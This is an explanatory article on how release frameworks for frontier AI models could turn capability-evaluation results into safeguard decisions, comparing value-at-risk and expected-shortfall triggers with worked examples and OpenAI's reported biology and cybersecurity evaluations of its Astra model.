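# Quantile and tail-average triggers for dangerous AI capabilities: what each rule ignores

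## Release triggers and two ways to summarise the worst results

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, test each new one for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or making a biological weapon. Many of these companies have published a release framework, a policy that sets out which test findings require which safeguards before they use or release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, listed twelve developers with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

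Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too risky to release without further protection. OpenAI applied one such threshold in September 2026. Its report *Path to Astra* said that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore made Astra its first model to be placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

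A trigger is a rule for deciding from evaluation results whether a model requires extra safeguards. The decision is yes or no, but the evidence may be hundreds of conflicting test results. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as one of the field's open questions. Risk theory offers two candidate rules. Under a quantile rule, safeguards are required if a chosen percentile near the top of the results, such as the 95th, reaches a set level. Under a tail-average rule, they are required if the mean of the results beyond that percentile reaches the level.

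### What an evaluation produces

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a dangerous domain. Testers might ask the model to break into a mock company network or find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They give it tools and usually let it try more than once. An outcome is the result of one run, in which one model attempts one task once.

Repeated attempts at the same task can end very differently, because a language model generates text partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises current safety evaluations for searching for inputs that yield harmful outputs while neglecting that a single input can produce many different outputs, of which the harmful ones may be rare. Tasks with many steps leave more room for chance. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that runs of language-model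 agents seldom reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes, and that every run requires several calls to the model. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training.

Suppose a developer sets a model 20 cyberattack tasks and allows five attempts at each, which yields 100 outcomes. Graders give each outcome a severity score, a whole number from 0 to 100 that is higher for more dangerous outcomes. A 10 might mean that the model explained a well-known flaw, and a 92 that it took over a mock network unaided. In this example, 94 of the outcomes score below 40 and average 10. The other six score 40, 42, 45, 51, 60 and 92.

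Together the scores form a distribution of severity. L denotes the severity of an outcome drawn at random from the hundred, and P(L ≤ x) is the share of outcomes that score x or less. That share rises from zero to one as x increases, and it contains all the information in the scores except which run produced each one. To get a yes-or-no answer, the developer has to reduce the distribution to one number and compare that number with a threshold.

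The mean is a poor summary of the worst results because one extreme run barely changes it. The mean here is 12.7, and it would still be about 12.4 if the worst run had scored 60 instead of 92, although the difference between those two scores may be the most important thing the evaluation found. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues more generally that when losses have a long tail, the tail is what matters and the mean does not summarise it. The paper compares AI safety with nuclear regulation, where regulators do not judge a plant by its expected outcome. At the other extreme, a developer could look only at the highest score, but then the decision would depend on one run and on whether the graders scored it correctly. The quantile and the tail average both lie between these extremes.

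### The quantile

Both measures start from a confidence level, α, which is the share of outcomes lying below the tail. At α = 0.95 the tail is the worst 5%. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the α-quantile of severity:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

We can find VaR by raising x from a low value until at least 95% of the outcomes score x or less. At x = 39 the share is 94%, since six outcomes score higher. At x = 40 it reaches 95%, so VaR is 40. For n equally weighted results, VaR is always the αn-th smallest, here the 95th of 100, with αn rounded up if it is not a whole number.

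A quantile trigger fires when VaR reaches a set line. For a finite list of results, this happens exactly when more than 5% of the outcomes score at or above the line. If the line is 40, six outcomes reach it and the trigger fires, but if the line is 42, only five do and it stays off. How far those outcomes lie above the line does not affect whether the trigger fires. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the general point that a guarantee stated in VaR limits how often failures occur but gives no information about how severe they are.

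### The tail average

Expected shortfall, or ES, averages over the tail:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

The integral adds up every quantile from the 95th percentile to the top, and dividing it by 0.05, the width of the tail, gives their average. With a hundred outcomes, the quantile rises in steps, each 0.01 wide. It is 42 for u between 0.95 and 0.96, then 45, 51, 60 and 92 over the next four steps. The integral is therefore 0.01 × (42 + 45 + 51 + 60 + 92) = 2.90, and the tail average is 2.90 / 0.05 = 58.

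For n equally weighted results, ES is the mean of the worst (1 − α)n. When that number is not whole, one result counts in part. At α = 0.95, the tail of 30 results contains one and a half of them, so the highest score counts fully and the second-highest counts half. With 20 results, the tail is a single run, so ES is the highest score and VaR is the second-highest.

A tail-average trigger fires when ES reaches a set threshold. ES is never below VaR at the same α, because it averages quantiles that are all at least as high as VaR. A developer that switched from VaR to ES and kept the same threshold would therefore get a trigger at least as strict as before. Any fair comparison of the two rules has to account for the threshold each one uses.

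The lecture notes give a second reading of ES, in terms of utility. If someone reweights the outcomes to make the average as bad as possible, but can raise no weight to more than 1/(1 − α) times its original value, the worst average they can reach is exactly ES. At α = 0.95 the limit is twenty times the original weight. In the example, each outcome's weight can therefore rise from 1% to at most 20%, and the most damaging choice is to put 20% on each of the five worst runs, which again gives an average of 58. This reading suits misuse rather well, because a person who wants to cause harm will not spread effort evenly over a developer's test tasks, but will return to the kinds of task where the model does best. However, the limit of twenty times may not be the right one, since it follows from the choice of α and not from evidence about attackers.

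### Names, signs and variants

Both measures come from finance. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, called VaR the most popular measure for calculating how much capital an institution needs to stay solvent. Bank regulators have since moved towards ES, which is also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk, expected tail loss and superquantile.

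Formulas in different papers can follow different conventions for the sign and for the meaning of α. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* scores runs by their return, and the lecture notes use utility, so in both a low number is bad and the tail lies at the bottom. Some authors use α for the size of the tail, so their 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 here.

The definitions also vary, and on a short list of test results the differences can decide whether a trigger fires. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, defines VaR with strict inequalities instead of the ones above. On the hundred scores, this definition gives 42 instead of 40. It also fits the plain-language description in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), where VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases and ES is the expected loss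 in those cases. ES is the same under both definitions of VaR, because the two versions of the quantile differ only at isolated values of u, which don't affect the integral.

ES has a more troublesome variant, the mean of all outcomes that score at or above VaR. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in the answers of language models, uses this variant as its tail measure, at α = 0.95. In the example, the variant also includes the score of 40 and gives 55 instead of 58. Ties widen the gap. On a coarse scale from 0 to 4, suppose 80 of 100 runs score 0, 18 score 1 and two score 4. VaR is 1. The five worst runs score 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, so ES is 2.2. But 20 runs score at or above VaR, and their mean is only 1.3. A trigger set at 2 would therefore fire if it used ES but not if it used the variant.

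*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that most definitions of ES agree when losses vary continuously but can give different values when the distribution has jumps, as every finite list of scores does. It also identifies a definition that is coherent for any distribution. A coherent measure satisfies a short list of consistency conditions, one of which is that the risk of two portfolios combined never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The integral formula has this property, which VaR in general lacks. A release framework should state the formula it uses, because the name "CVaR" alone doesn't specify which number testers should compute.

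### From bank losses to test runs

In a bank, L is the loss on a portfolio over some period, and the probabilities describe what markets may do. In a capability evaluation, P(L ≤ x) is a share of test runs, and the developer chose the tasks and the number of attempts. A VaR of 40 means that 95% of those runs scored 40 or less. The chance of a harmful event after release also depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and which safeguards are in place, so the remaining 5% is not an estimate of that chance. ES likewise describes only how dangerous the model was in its worst test runs, and linking that to harm in the world requires a further argument.

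Comparing quantile and tail-average triggers therefore means applying risk measurement theory to release rules, not describing what developers do now. The capability thresholds and assessment procedures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* do not mention VaR or ES under any of their names. Researchers have begun to use these measures on AI systems for other purposes. *SHARP* ranks language models by the worst 5% of their answers to a fixed set of prompts, and Perrier applies scenario modelling to a simulated delivery business in which AI takes over some of the steps. Neither work proposes a rule for withholding a model or adding safeguards to it.

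## The same test results under both rules

None of these policies or papers contains a real release trigger of either kind, so this example is invented. Suppose a developer tests four models, A, B, C and D, and collects 100 outcomes from each, scored from 0 to 100. The confidence level is 0.95, so each model's tail is its worst five runs. The developer adds safeguards under the quantile rule if VaR reaches 45, and under the tail-average rule if ES reaches 65.

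All four models score 10 in ninety of their runs. A, B and D score 40 in another five and differ only in the remaining five. C scores 40 in four runs and 50 in six.

| Invented model | Scores above 40 | Runs at 45 or more | VaR | ES | Highest score | Which trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42, 44, 46, 48, 50 | 3 | 40 | 46 | 50 | neither |
| B | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 100 | tail average |
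| C | 50 (six times) | 6 | 50 | 50 | 50 | quantile |
| D | 41, 42, 43, 44, 100 | 1 | 40 | 54 | 100 | neither |

VaR is the 95th score from the bottom. For A, B and D, this is the last of the five 40s. Only 94 of C's runs score 40 or less, so its VaR is 50. ES is the mean of the five highest scores, which for B is (60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 5 = 80.

The quantile trigger fires only for C, even though each of B's five worst runs was more dangerous than any of C's. The tail-average trigger fires only for B. Neither fires for D, which reached the top of the scale once. A maximum trigger, which fires when any single verified outcome reaches a set threshold, would fire for both B and D at any threshold above 50.

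A result that occurs in only one run in a hundred can still matter, because an attacker can try again. If D had an independent 1% chance of scoring 100 on each run, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting that score at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance would be 95%. Banks don't face quite the same problem, because nobody can rerun a trading day until the worst outcome occurs.

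Some of the disagreement comes from where the developer set the lines. A tail-average line of 48 would fire for B, C and D but not A. No quantile line can separate A from B and D at this confidence level, because all three have a VaR of 40. A quantile line of 40 or lower fires for all four models, a line from 41 to 50 fires only for C, and a higher line never fires. The developer could therefore fix the tail-average rule's miss on C by moving the line, but not the quantile rule's miss on B.

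### Severity beyond the quantile

A quantile trigger limits how many runs may reach the line and sets no condition on how far they go past it. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, express this as an equivalence. The exceedance probability is the chance that an outcome is more severe than a given level x, and a cap on it is the same thing as a cap on VaR:

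P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α exactly when VaR_α(L) ≤ x

With whole-number scores, VaR is therefore 44 or below exactly when at most 5% of runs score above 44. The trigger fires for C and not for B only because C has six such runs and B has five.

Once a run has passed the line, a higher score does not change the count. All of A's five worst runs could rise to 100 and VaR would still be 40, although ES would go from 46 to 100. On a scale with no upper end, they could rise without limit and VaR would not change. But a small difference near the line can change the result. If one of B's five runs at 40 had scored 45, six runs would have reached the line, VaR would have been 45, and the trigger would have fired.

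This is an old complaint in finance. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, list it as one of the two most important criticisms of VaR, and *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* calls VaR a "best of worst cases scenario". Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of traders who sell options that pay out only after a large market move. These traders usually collect a fee and lose nothing, but a rare move can cost them an enormous amount, which VaR may not reflect. In one of their tutorial's case studies, the portfolio with the lowest VaR had a largest loss about 20% greater than that of the portfolio with the lowest ES. A developer that kept adjusting a model until its VaR fell below the line might likewise end up with worse results in the tail.

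The obvious reply is to raise the confidence level. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, favour median shortfall, which in effect does this. It is the median of the tail instead of its mean, and it equals VaR at a confidence level of (1 + α)/2, here 0.975. Median shortfall is 46 for A, 80 for B, 50 for C and 43 for D, so a line at 65 would lead to the same four decisions as ES. However, the severity of each model's two worst runs no longer affects the result, and D has the lowest value even though it scored 100 on one of those runs.

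### The cliff at 5%

The quantile can also jump when the share of dangerous runs barely changes. Suppose a model scores 10 when it fails and 100, a catastrophic result, when it succeeds. Over 1,000 runs, VaR is the 950th-lowest score, which is 10 if 49 runs are catastrophic and 100 if 51 are.

| Share of runs that score 100 | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 28 |
| 3% | 10 | 64 |
| 4.9% | 10 | 98.2 |
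| 5.1% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |

A catastrophic mode with a 4.9% share has no effect on the quantile, but at 5.1% it determines the quantile completely. A developer that tracked only the quantile (VaR) across model versions would get no warning as the share rose from 1% to 4.9%.

ES rises steadily over the same range, by 18 points for each percentage point. With a line at 65, the tail-average trigger fires once 31 of the 1,000 runs are catastrophic, whereas the quantile trigger needs 51. One more catastrophic run can still change the decision, as under any yes-or-no rule, but the developer can see ES approaching the line beforehand. Above 5%, this advantage disappears because both measures are at 100, whether the model succeeds in one run out of ten or in every run.

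Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, explain when such jumps happen. The function P(L ≤ x) is flat wherever there is a gap between scores. If it is flat at exactly the height α, VaR is the lower edge of the gap, and even the slightest increase in α moves it to the upper edge. They call this instability "distressing" in a measure that very large sums may depend on.

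A, B and D are in this position, since exactly 95% of their runs score 40 or less. B's gap runs from 40 to 60. Raising α from 0.95 to 0.951 would lift B's VaR from 40 to 60 but its ES only from 80 to 80.4. Perrier's definition of VaR uses strict inequalities and gives 60 for B even at α = 0.95, so the quantile trigger would fire. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) lists continuity in the confidence level among the properties that distinguish ES from VaR.

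### How the tail average moves

With 100 outcomes at α = 0.95, raising one of the five highest scores by d points raises ES by d/5. For n equally weighted outcomes, the increase is

d / (n(1 − α))

This applies to a run that is already in the tail. When a run enters the tail from below, only the difference between its new score and the score of the run it displaces counts toward ES. If one of A's ninety runs at 10 had scored 100, it would have replaced the run at 42 in the tail, and ES would have risen by (100 − 42)/5 = 11.6 points.

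A second formula for ES makes its relation to VaR plain:

ES_α(L) = VaR_α(L) + E[(L − VaR_α(L))⁺] / (1 − α)

The symbol ⁺ means that negative differences count as zero, and E is the average over all outcomes. For B, the five worst runs exceed the VaR of 40 by 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. These excesses total 200, or an average of 2 over all 100 runs. Dividing by 0.05 gives 40, and adding the VaR of 40 gives 80. For C, the second term is zero because no run scores above its VaR of 50. A quantile trigger uses only the first term, so it gives the same result for A and B, which differ only in the second term.

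Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that replacing VaR in the formula with any other number c never gives a result lower than ES, and Sarykalin and colleagues use this property to calculate ES. Raising c by one point adds one point to the first term. It also reduces the excess of every run above c by one point, which lowers the second term by the share of those runs divided by 0.05. The total falls as long as more than 5% of runs lie above c and stops falling when 5% do, which is where VaR is. With c = 30, the result for B is 90 instead of 80. A tester who gets the quantile wrong in this formula will therefore never understate ES for the given scores.

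*SHARP* uses a variant, the mean of every run at or above VaR, which can err in the other direction. For B, this mean includes the five runs at 40 and is only 60, so a trigger set at 65 would not fire.

### What the tail average leaves out

D has an ES of 54, and so would a model whose five worst runs all scored 54, even though D reached the top of the scale and the other model never scored above 54. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020) point out in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* that ES cannot distinguish tails with the same mean, because it is an average.

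They illustrate this with two normally distributed losses, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At a confidence level of 99%, ES is about 1.33 for both. But in the worst 0.25% of cases, the average loss is about 1.39 for the narrow distribution and 1.55 for the wide one. VaR at 99% is even less helpful because it is higher for the narrow distribution (1.29) than for the wide one (1.16). They propose limiting ES at several confidence levels at once, which is one of the rules that combine measures.

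Each run also counts for less as the tail gets larger. With 100 outcomes, each run in the tail has a fifth of the weight in ES. For D to reach the line of 65, its worst run would have had to score 155, which the scale does not allow. With 1,000 outcomes, the tail holds fifty runs and each has a fiftieth of the weight. If 49 of them scored 42 and one scored 100, ES would be about 43, lower than the value for A. An extreme score is diluted in this way when it is rare even within the tail. Testing D more would not by itself dilute its high scores, because if D really scores 100 in 1% of runs, about ten of the 1,000 would score 100 and ES would stay roughly the same.

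Kou and Peng show that there is no limit to how severe such a result can be. In their construction, most of the tail lies a little above VaR, and a small share of it sits at one extreme severity, s. As s grows, the share shrinks just fast enough to keep the mean of the tail constant. Suppose that the ordinary part of the tail averages 44 and that ES is to stay at 54, as for D. The extreme result must then make up 10/(s − 44) of the tail. On a scale with no upper end, the following cases all have the same ES:

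| Extreme severity s | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 run in 110 |
| 1,000 | about 1 run in 1,900 |
| 10,000 | about 1 run in 20,000 |

They conclude from this that ES can fail to reveal a large loss in the same way as the median shortfall does, which slightly overstates the similarity. The median of the tail stays the same however severe the extreme result becomes, as long as that result makes up less than half of the tail. At a fixed probability, a worse result always raises ES, which stays the same only if the result becomes rarer in proportion. The example does show that ES treats a severity of 10,000 once in 20,000 runs as no worse than a severity of 100 once in 110. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the numbers stand for, and many people would find it unacceptable for a harm that society could not recover from.

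Outcomes below the cut have no effect on ES. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) defines a tail risk measure as one whose value depends only on the distribution beyond a given quantile. VaR and ES both meet the definition (for VaR, with the quantile taken at the upper edge of any gap), and the mean does not. If A had scored 40 in the ninety runs where it scored 10, its VaR would still be 40 and its ES 46, but its mean would have risen from 13.3 to 40.3. C is more troubling. Its VaR and ES are both 50, as they would be if it had scored 50 in all hundred runs, so a model that does something dangerous in 6% of attempts gets the same two numbers as one that does it every time.

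### Tails in tests of language models

The four models have deliberately odd tails, and the two rules often agree when the tails are smoother. If severity were normally distributed, VaR at 0.95 would be the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, and ES would be the mean plus 2.06. Both measures would then rank models with the same mean in the same order. The rules disagree as sharply as they do on B and C only when some models have much longer tails than others.

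Some evidence suggests that language models have long tails. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that searches step by step for more extreme responses and tracks how probable they are. It tests ten open-weight models for two kinds of unwanted behaviour, and two frontier models for one kind, over-generation. Each step further into the tail found more severe behaviour than the last, and a quantile taken at an early step would not have reflected the behaviour found later. However, over-generation is very different from breaking into a network, and the finding may not apply to dangerous capabilities.

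*SHARP* compares models directly by mean and tail average, but not by quantile. It put 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models and had three language models, two of them among the eleven, grade the answers for harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mean harm score of 0.46 and a tail average of 3.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a mean of 0.45 and a tail average of 3.78. *SHARP* also sets out a screening rule for people choosing among existing models, which excludes any model whose tail average exceeds a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 3.6, this rule would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude's mean is slightly lower.

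These results support tail measures less than they first appear to. The two models just mentioned are the only pair, out of 55, that the mean and the tail average rank differently. The gap between them may also be due to sampling error, since about a fifth of all pairs were statistically indistinguishable, and these were mostly close neighbours. A developer that ranked the models by their means would have lost very little on this set of prompts. Capability evaluations may well differ, because a ten-step cyberattack tends to fail early or succeed completely, which produces gaps and extreme scores. But this is a conjecture, and a developer would have to check it on its own tests.

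### The case for the quantile rule

Sometimes the severity beyond the line doesn't matter. Suppose that a score of 45 marks the point at which a model produces a working attack, and that any working attack calls for the same safeguards. The developer then needs to know how often the model reaches that score. C, with six such runs, is worse on this measure than B, with five, and much worse than D, with one. The quantile trigger tests this frequency directly, unlike the tail-average trigger. Engineers often set requirements in this form, for example that a system must meet demand with a stated probability. Sarykalin and colleagues note that percentile measures are used in the nuclear, aerospace and military fields.

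Even here, the trigger shows only whether more than 5% of runs are at or above the line. The share itself is more informative and no harder to calculate. It is 3% for A, 5% for B, 6% for C and 1% for D. Publishing it would also reduce the effect of the sharp cutoff, since readers would see that one more such run would have set off the trigger for B.

The quantile rule also requires less of the scores. Graders only have to put outcomes in the right order and agree on which ones reach the line. For an average, the distances between scores must also be meaningful. D has a higher ES than C only because its worst run scored 100. If the graders had used a scale that gave the same run 80, the two would tie, and at 70, D's ES would be 48 and C would rank above it, with no change in what either model did. The source of the severity scores therefore matters more for the tail-average rule. *SHARP* is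 open to this objection because it describes its risk scores as meaningful only in their order and then averages them.

Testers know least about the far tail of the distribution. VaR ignores extreme losses, which Sarykalin and colleagues consider an advantage when the available model of the tail is poor, because a bad estimate then cannot distort the result. They recommend ES when the tail estimates are good. This advice is troubling for a release decision because the outcomes that are hardest to estimate may also be the ones that the safeguards exist to prevent.

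They also observe that the preferred measure may depend on who bears the losses. A trader may favour VaR because it leaves room for large, rare losses that the trader will not have to cover. The firm's owner, who has to cover them, will probably favour ES. An AI developer resembles the owner in some respects, as a catastrophe involving its model could ruin it. But most of the harm from a major cyberattack or an engineered disease would fall on people outside the company, who have good reason to want a trigger that takes account of how bad the worst results are.

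## What developers' triggers measure today

The large developers' release frameworks don't require VaR or ES, but every developer has to turn many test results into one decision. A developer can compare an average score with a threshold, limit how often a bad result may occur, act on a single alarming success, count the tests the model passed, or weigh the evidence without a formula. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that each policy takes a distinct approach to risk management, so it isn't safe to generalise from one company to the rest.

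The best-documented case is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives many of the model's scores next to the thresholds OpenAI compared them with. It covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI did not use the same method to reach its decision in all three areas.

### The rules that applied to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and the Astra decisions depend on two of its levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process without people. These definitions contain no numbers, but OpenAI also has indicative thresholds, which are benchmark scores it treats as evidence that a model may have reached a level,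 but not as proof.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company considers the document, which mostly dates from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems OpenAI is now building. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promises a framework that brings safeguards together across training and deployment. It describes changes to how OpenAI trains and contains its models but sets no new capability thresholds.

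Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the same definition of Critical cybersecurity capability as before the announcement. At the end of September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. As of early December 2026, the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework is still version 2, from April 2025. So the rewrite has changed a good deal about how OpenAI works, but not yet what a test result has to show. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has its own risk tiers, but OpenAI designated Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

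### Four biology tests

OpenAI uses four tests for the High level in biology. All four concern practical laboratory work, because OpenAI believes learning it is one of the main obstacles for a novice.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
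| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The second score counts every refusal as a success, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions and a refusal would otherwise get no credit even when the model could have answered correctly. This gives an upper bound on what the model could have scored without refusing.

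On the tacit-knowledge test, this adjustment moves the score from below the threshold to above it. The threshold is 48 right answers out of 60 (80%), and counting sixteen failures as successes raises the score from 38 (63.33%) to 54 (90%). A milder correction, which leaves out those sixteen questions, would also put the score above the threshold, at 38 out of 44 (86%). SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately for biological risks, corrects for refusals in this milder way.

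Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests with the adjustment and on two without it. OpenAI concluded from the three results above the threshold that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change this. This decision looks like a count of tests passed, but OpenAI gives no rule for how many a model must pass, and it also considers red-teaming, external tests and earlier laboratory studies.

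A strict count of passed tests would have been unreliable here, because it could change even if the model didn't. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it believes they may no longer distinguish well between new models. Astra passed both, along with one of the other two tests. Retiring the first two would lower its count from three out of four to one out of two.

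### Averages of right and wrong answers

Within each test, the score is a mean. Suppose that a right answer has a severity of 1 and a wrong one a severity of 0, and that p is the share of right answers. The three measures are then:

mean = p

VaR_α = 1 if p > 1 − α, and 0 otherwise

ES_α = p / (1 − α), up to a maximum of 1

A threshold of 36.4% on the mean is therefore the same rule as a quantile trigger with α = 0.636, except when p is exactly 36.4%. This α is much closer to the median than to the 95th percentile. For ProtocolQA, the equivalent α is 0.46, which is below the median.

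If OpenAI had used VaR or ES at α = 0.95, either measure would have been 1 on all four tests, including the one Astra failed, because far more than 5% of Astra's answers were right on each. Tail measures are of little use for tests like these unless graders also record how dangerous each right answer is.

### The 80th percentile of experts

Three of the four thresholds are the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. It would be easy to take this for a quantile trigger, but the percentile describes the experts and not the model. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had 12 scientists with PhDs answer the questions, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. It then compared Astra's average score with that figure. The two rules look like this side by side:

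OpenAI's comparison: the model's average score ≥ the 80th percentile of the experts' scores

A quantile trigger: the 95th percentile of the model's outcomes ≥ a set line

The difference matters because models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two models both score 48% on the 156 questions. One always gets the same 75 questions right and always fails the others. The other has a 48% chance of getting any given question right on each attempt. Both exceed 36.4% by the same margin. But if users can make five independent attempts at each question, the first model still solves only 75 questions, while the second solves about 150 at least once.

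Raising the expert percentile would not reveal such differences. If OpenAI had used the best of the 12 scientists as its threshold, the model's average would have had to be higher to reach it, but the model's best or most dangerous answers would still have had no special weight.

The expert percentile also depends on a small number of people. Under the definition of a quantile used for VaR, the 80th percentile of 12 scores is the third-highest. ProtocolQA had 19 experts, so its 80th percentile is the fourth-highest score. The virology threshold comes from a larger group of 36 virologists recruited by SecureBio. Their mean score was 22.1%, and SecureBio reported that the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra scored so far above this threshold that a different group of virologists would probably not have changed the outcome.

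The tacit-knowledge test uses a consensus baseline of 80% as its threshold, rather than a percentile. The baseline is derived from the experts' most common answer to each question.

The tests for AI self-improvement use another percentile. MLE-Bench Revised gives the model 72 machine-learning problems, and OpenAI scores each solution by its percentile rank among reference solutions generated with extra computing effort. This percentile scores a single solution, so it is not a cut-off in the distribution of the model's results either.

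Comparing a model's average performance with an expert's makes some sense in biology. OpenAI expects that someone attempting a biological attack would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A novice usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a model that is occasionally brilliant may be less useful to them than one that is usually right. The mean measures this reliability fairly well. It is much less suitable where a user can easily check each attempt and needs only one to work, as is often true in cybersecurity.

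### Biology at the Critical level

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. It ran most of these tests on both Astra and a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The table shows the better result when both models took a test.

| Prediction test | Measure | Best result | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
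| AAV capsid packaging | rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 protein function | share of variation explained, averaged over three datasets | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | prediction error, lower is better | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Each result summarises a whole set of predictions, so one remarkable prediction would hardly affect it. Choosing the better of two models works a little like a maximum rule, but it compares averages rather than single outcomes.

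No result reached its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. The conclusion would have been the same whether OpenAI required one result to reach its threshold or three. However, OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says it found three of the four difficult to set. For those three, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

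On SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion test, the helpful-only version of Astra had a mean score of 0.728, compared with 0.726 for the same version of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also produced the first response that SecureBio had seen receive full credit on both of the test's criteria. The mean barely reflects this response, but a maximum trigger set at full credit would have fired for the first time. It is unclear whether it should have, because SecureBio's experts had doubts about how efficient and reliable the response would be in practice.

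The averages also rank models differently depending on the test. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had observed on it, but on WCB, another SecureBio test, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. Anyone who wants a single answer from these results has to decide how much weight to give each test.

### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition includes no average score or success rate.

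OpenAI first acted before it had decided whether Astra met this definition. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out the Critical level. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, without waiting for a score to cross a threshold. The formal designation followed on 1 September.

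The evidence for the designation included several benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

Some of these benchmarks combine a maximum with a mean. ExploitBench credits the model with what it achieves across five attempts at each task and then averages over the tasks. OpenAI also reports a four-attempt score on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering in which the model has to work out how a program functions without its source code. A challenge counts as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, and on this measure Astra solved 99.2% of 262 challenges, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.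 If every attempt at a task has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a success probability of p = 0.5 per attempt has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Best-of-several scores are therefore closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they can be high for a model that fails half the time.

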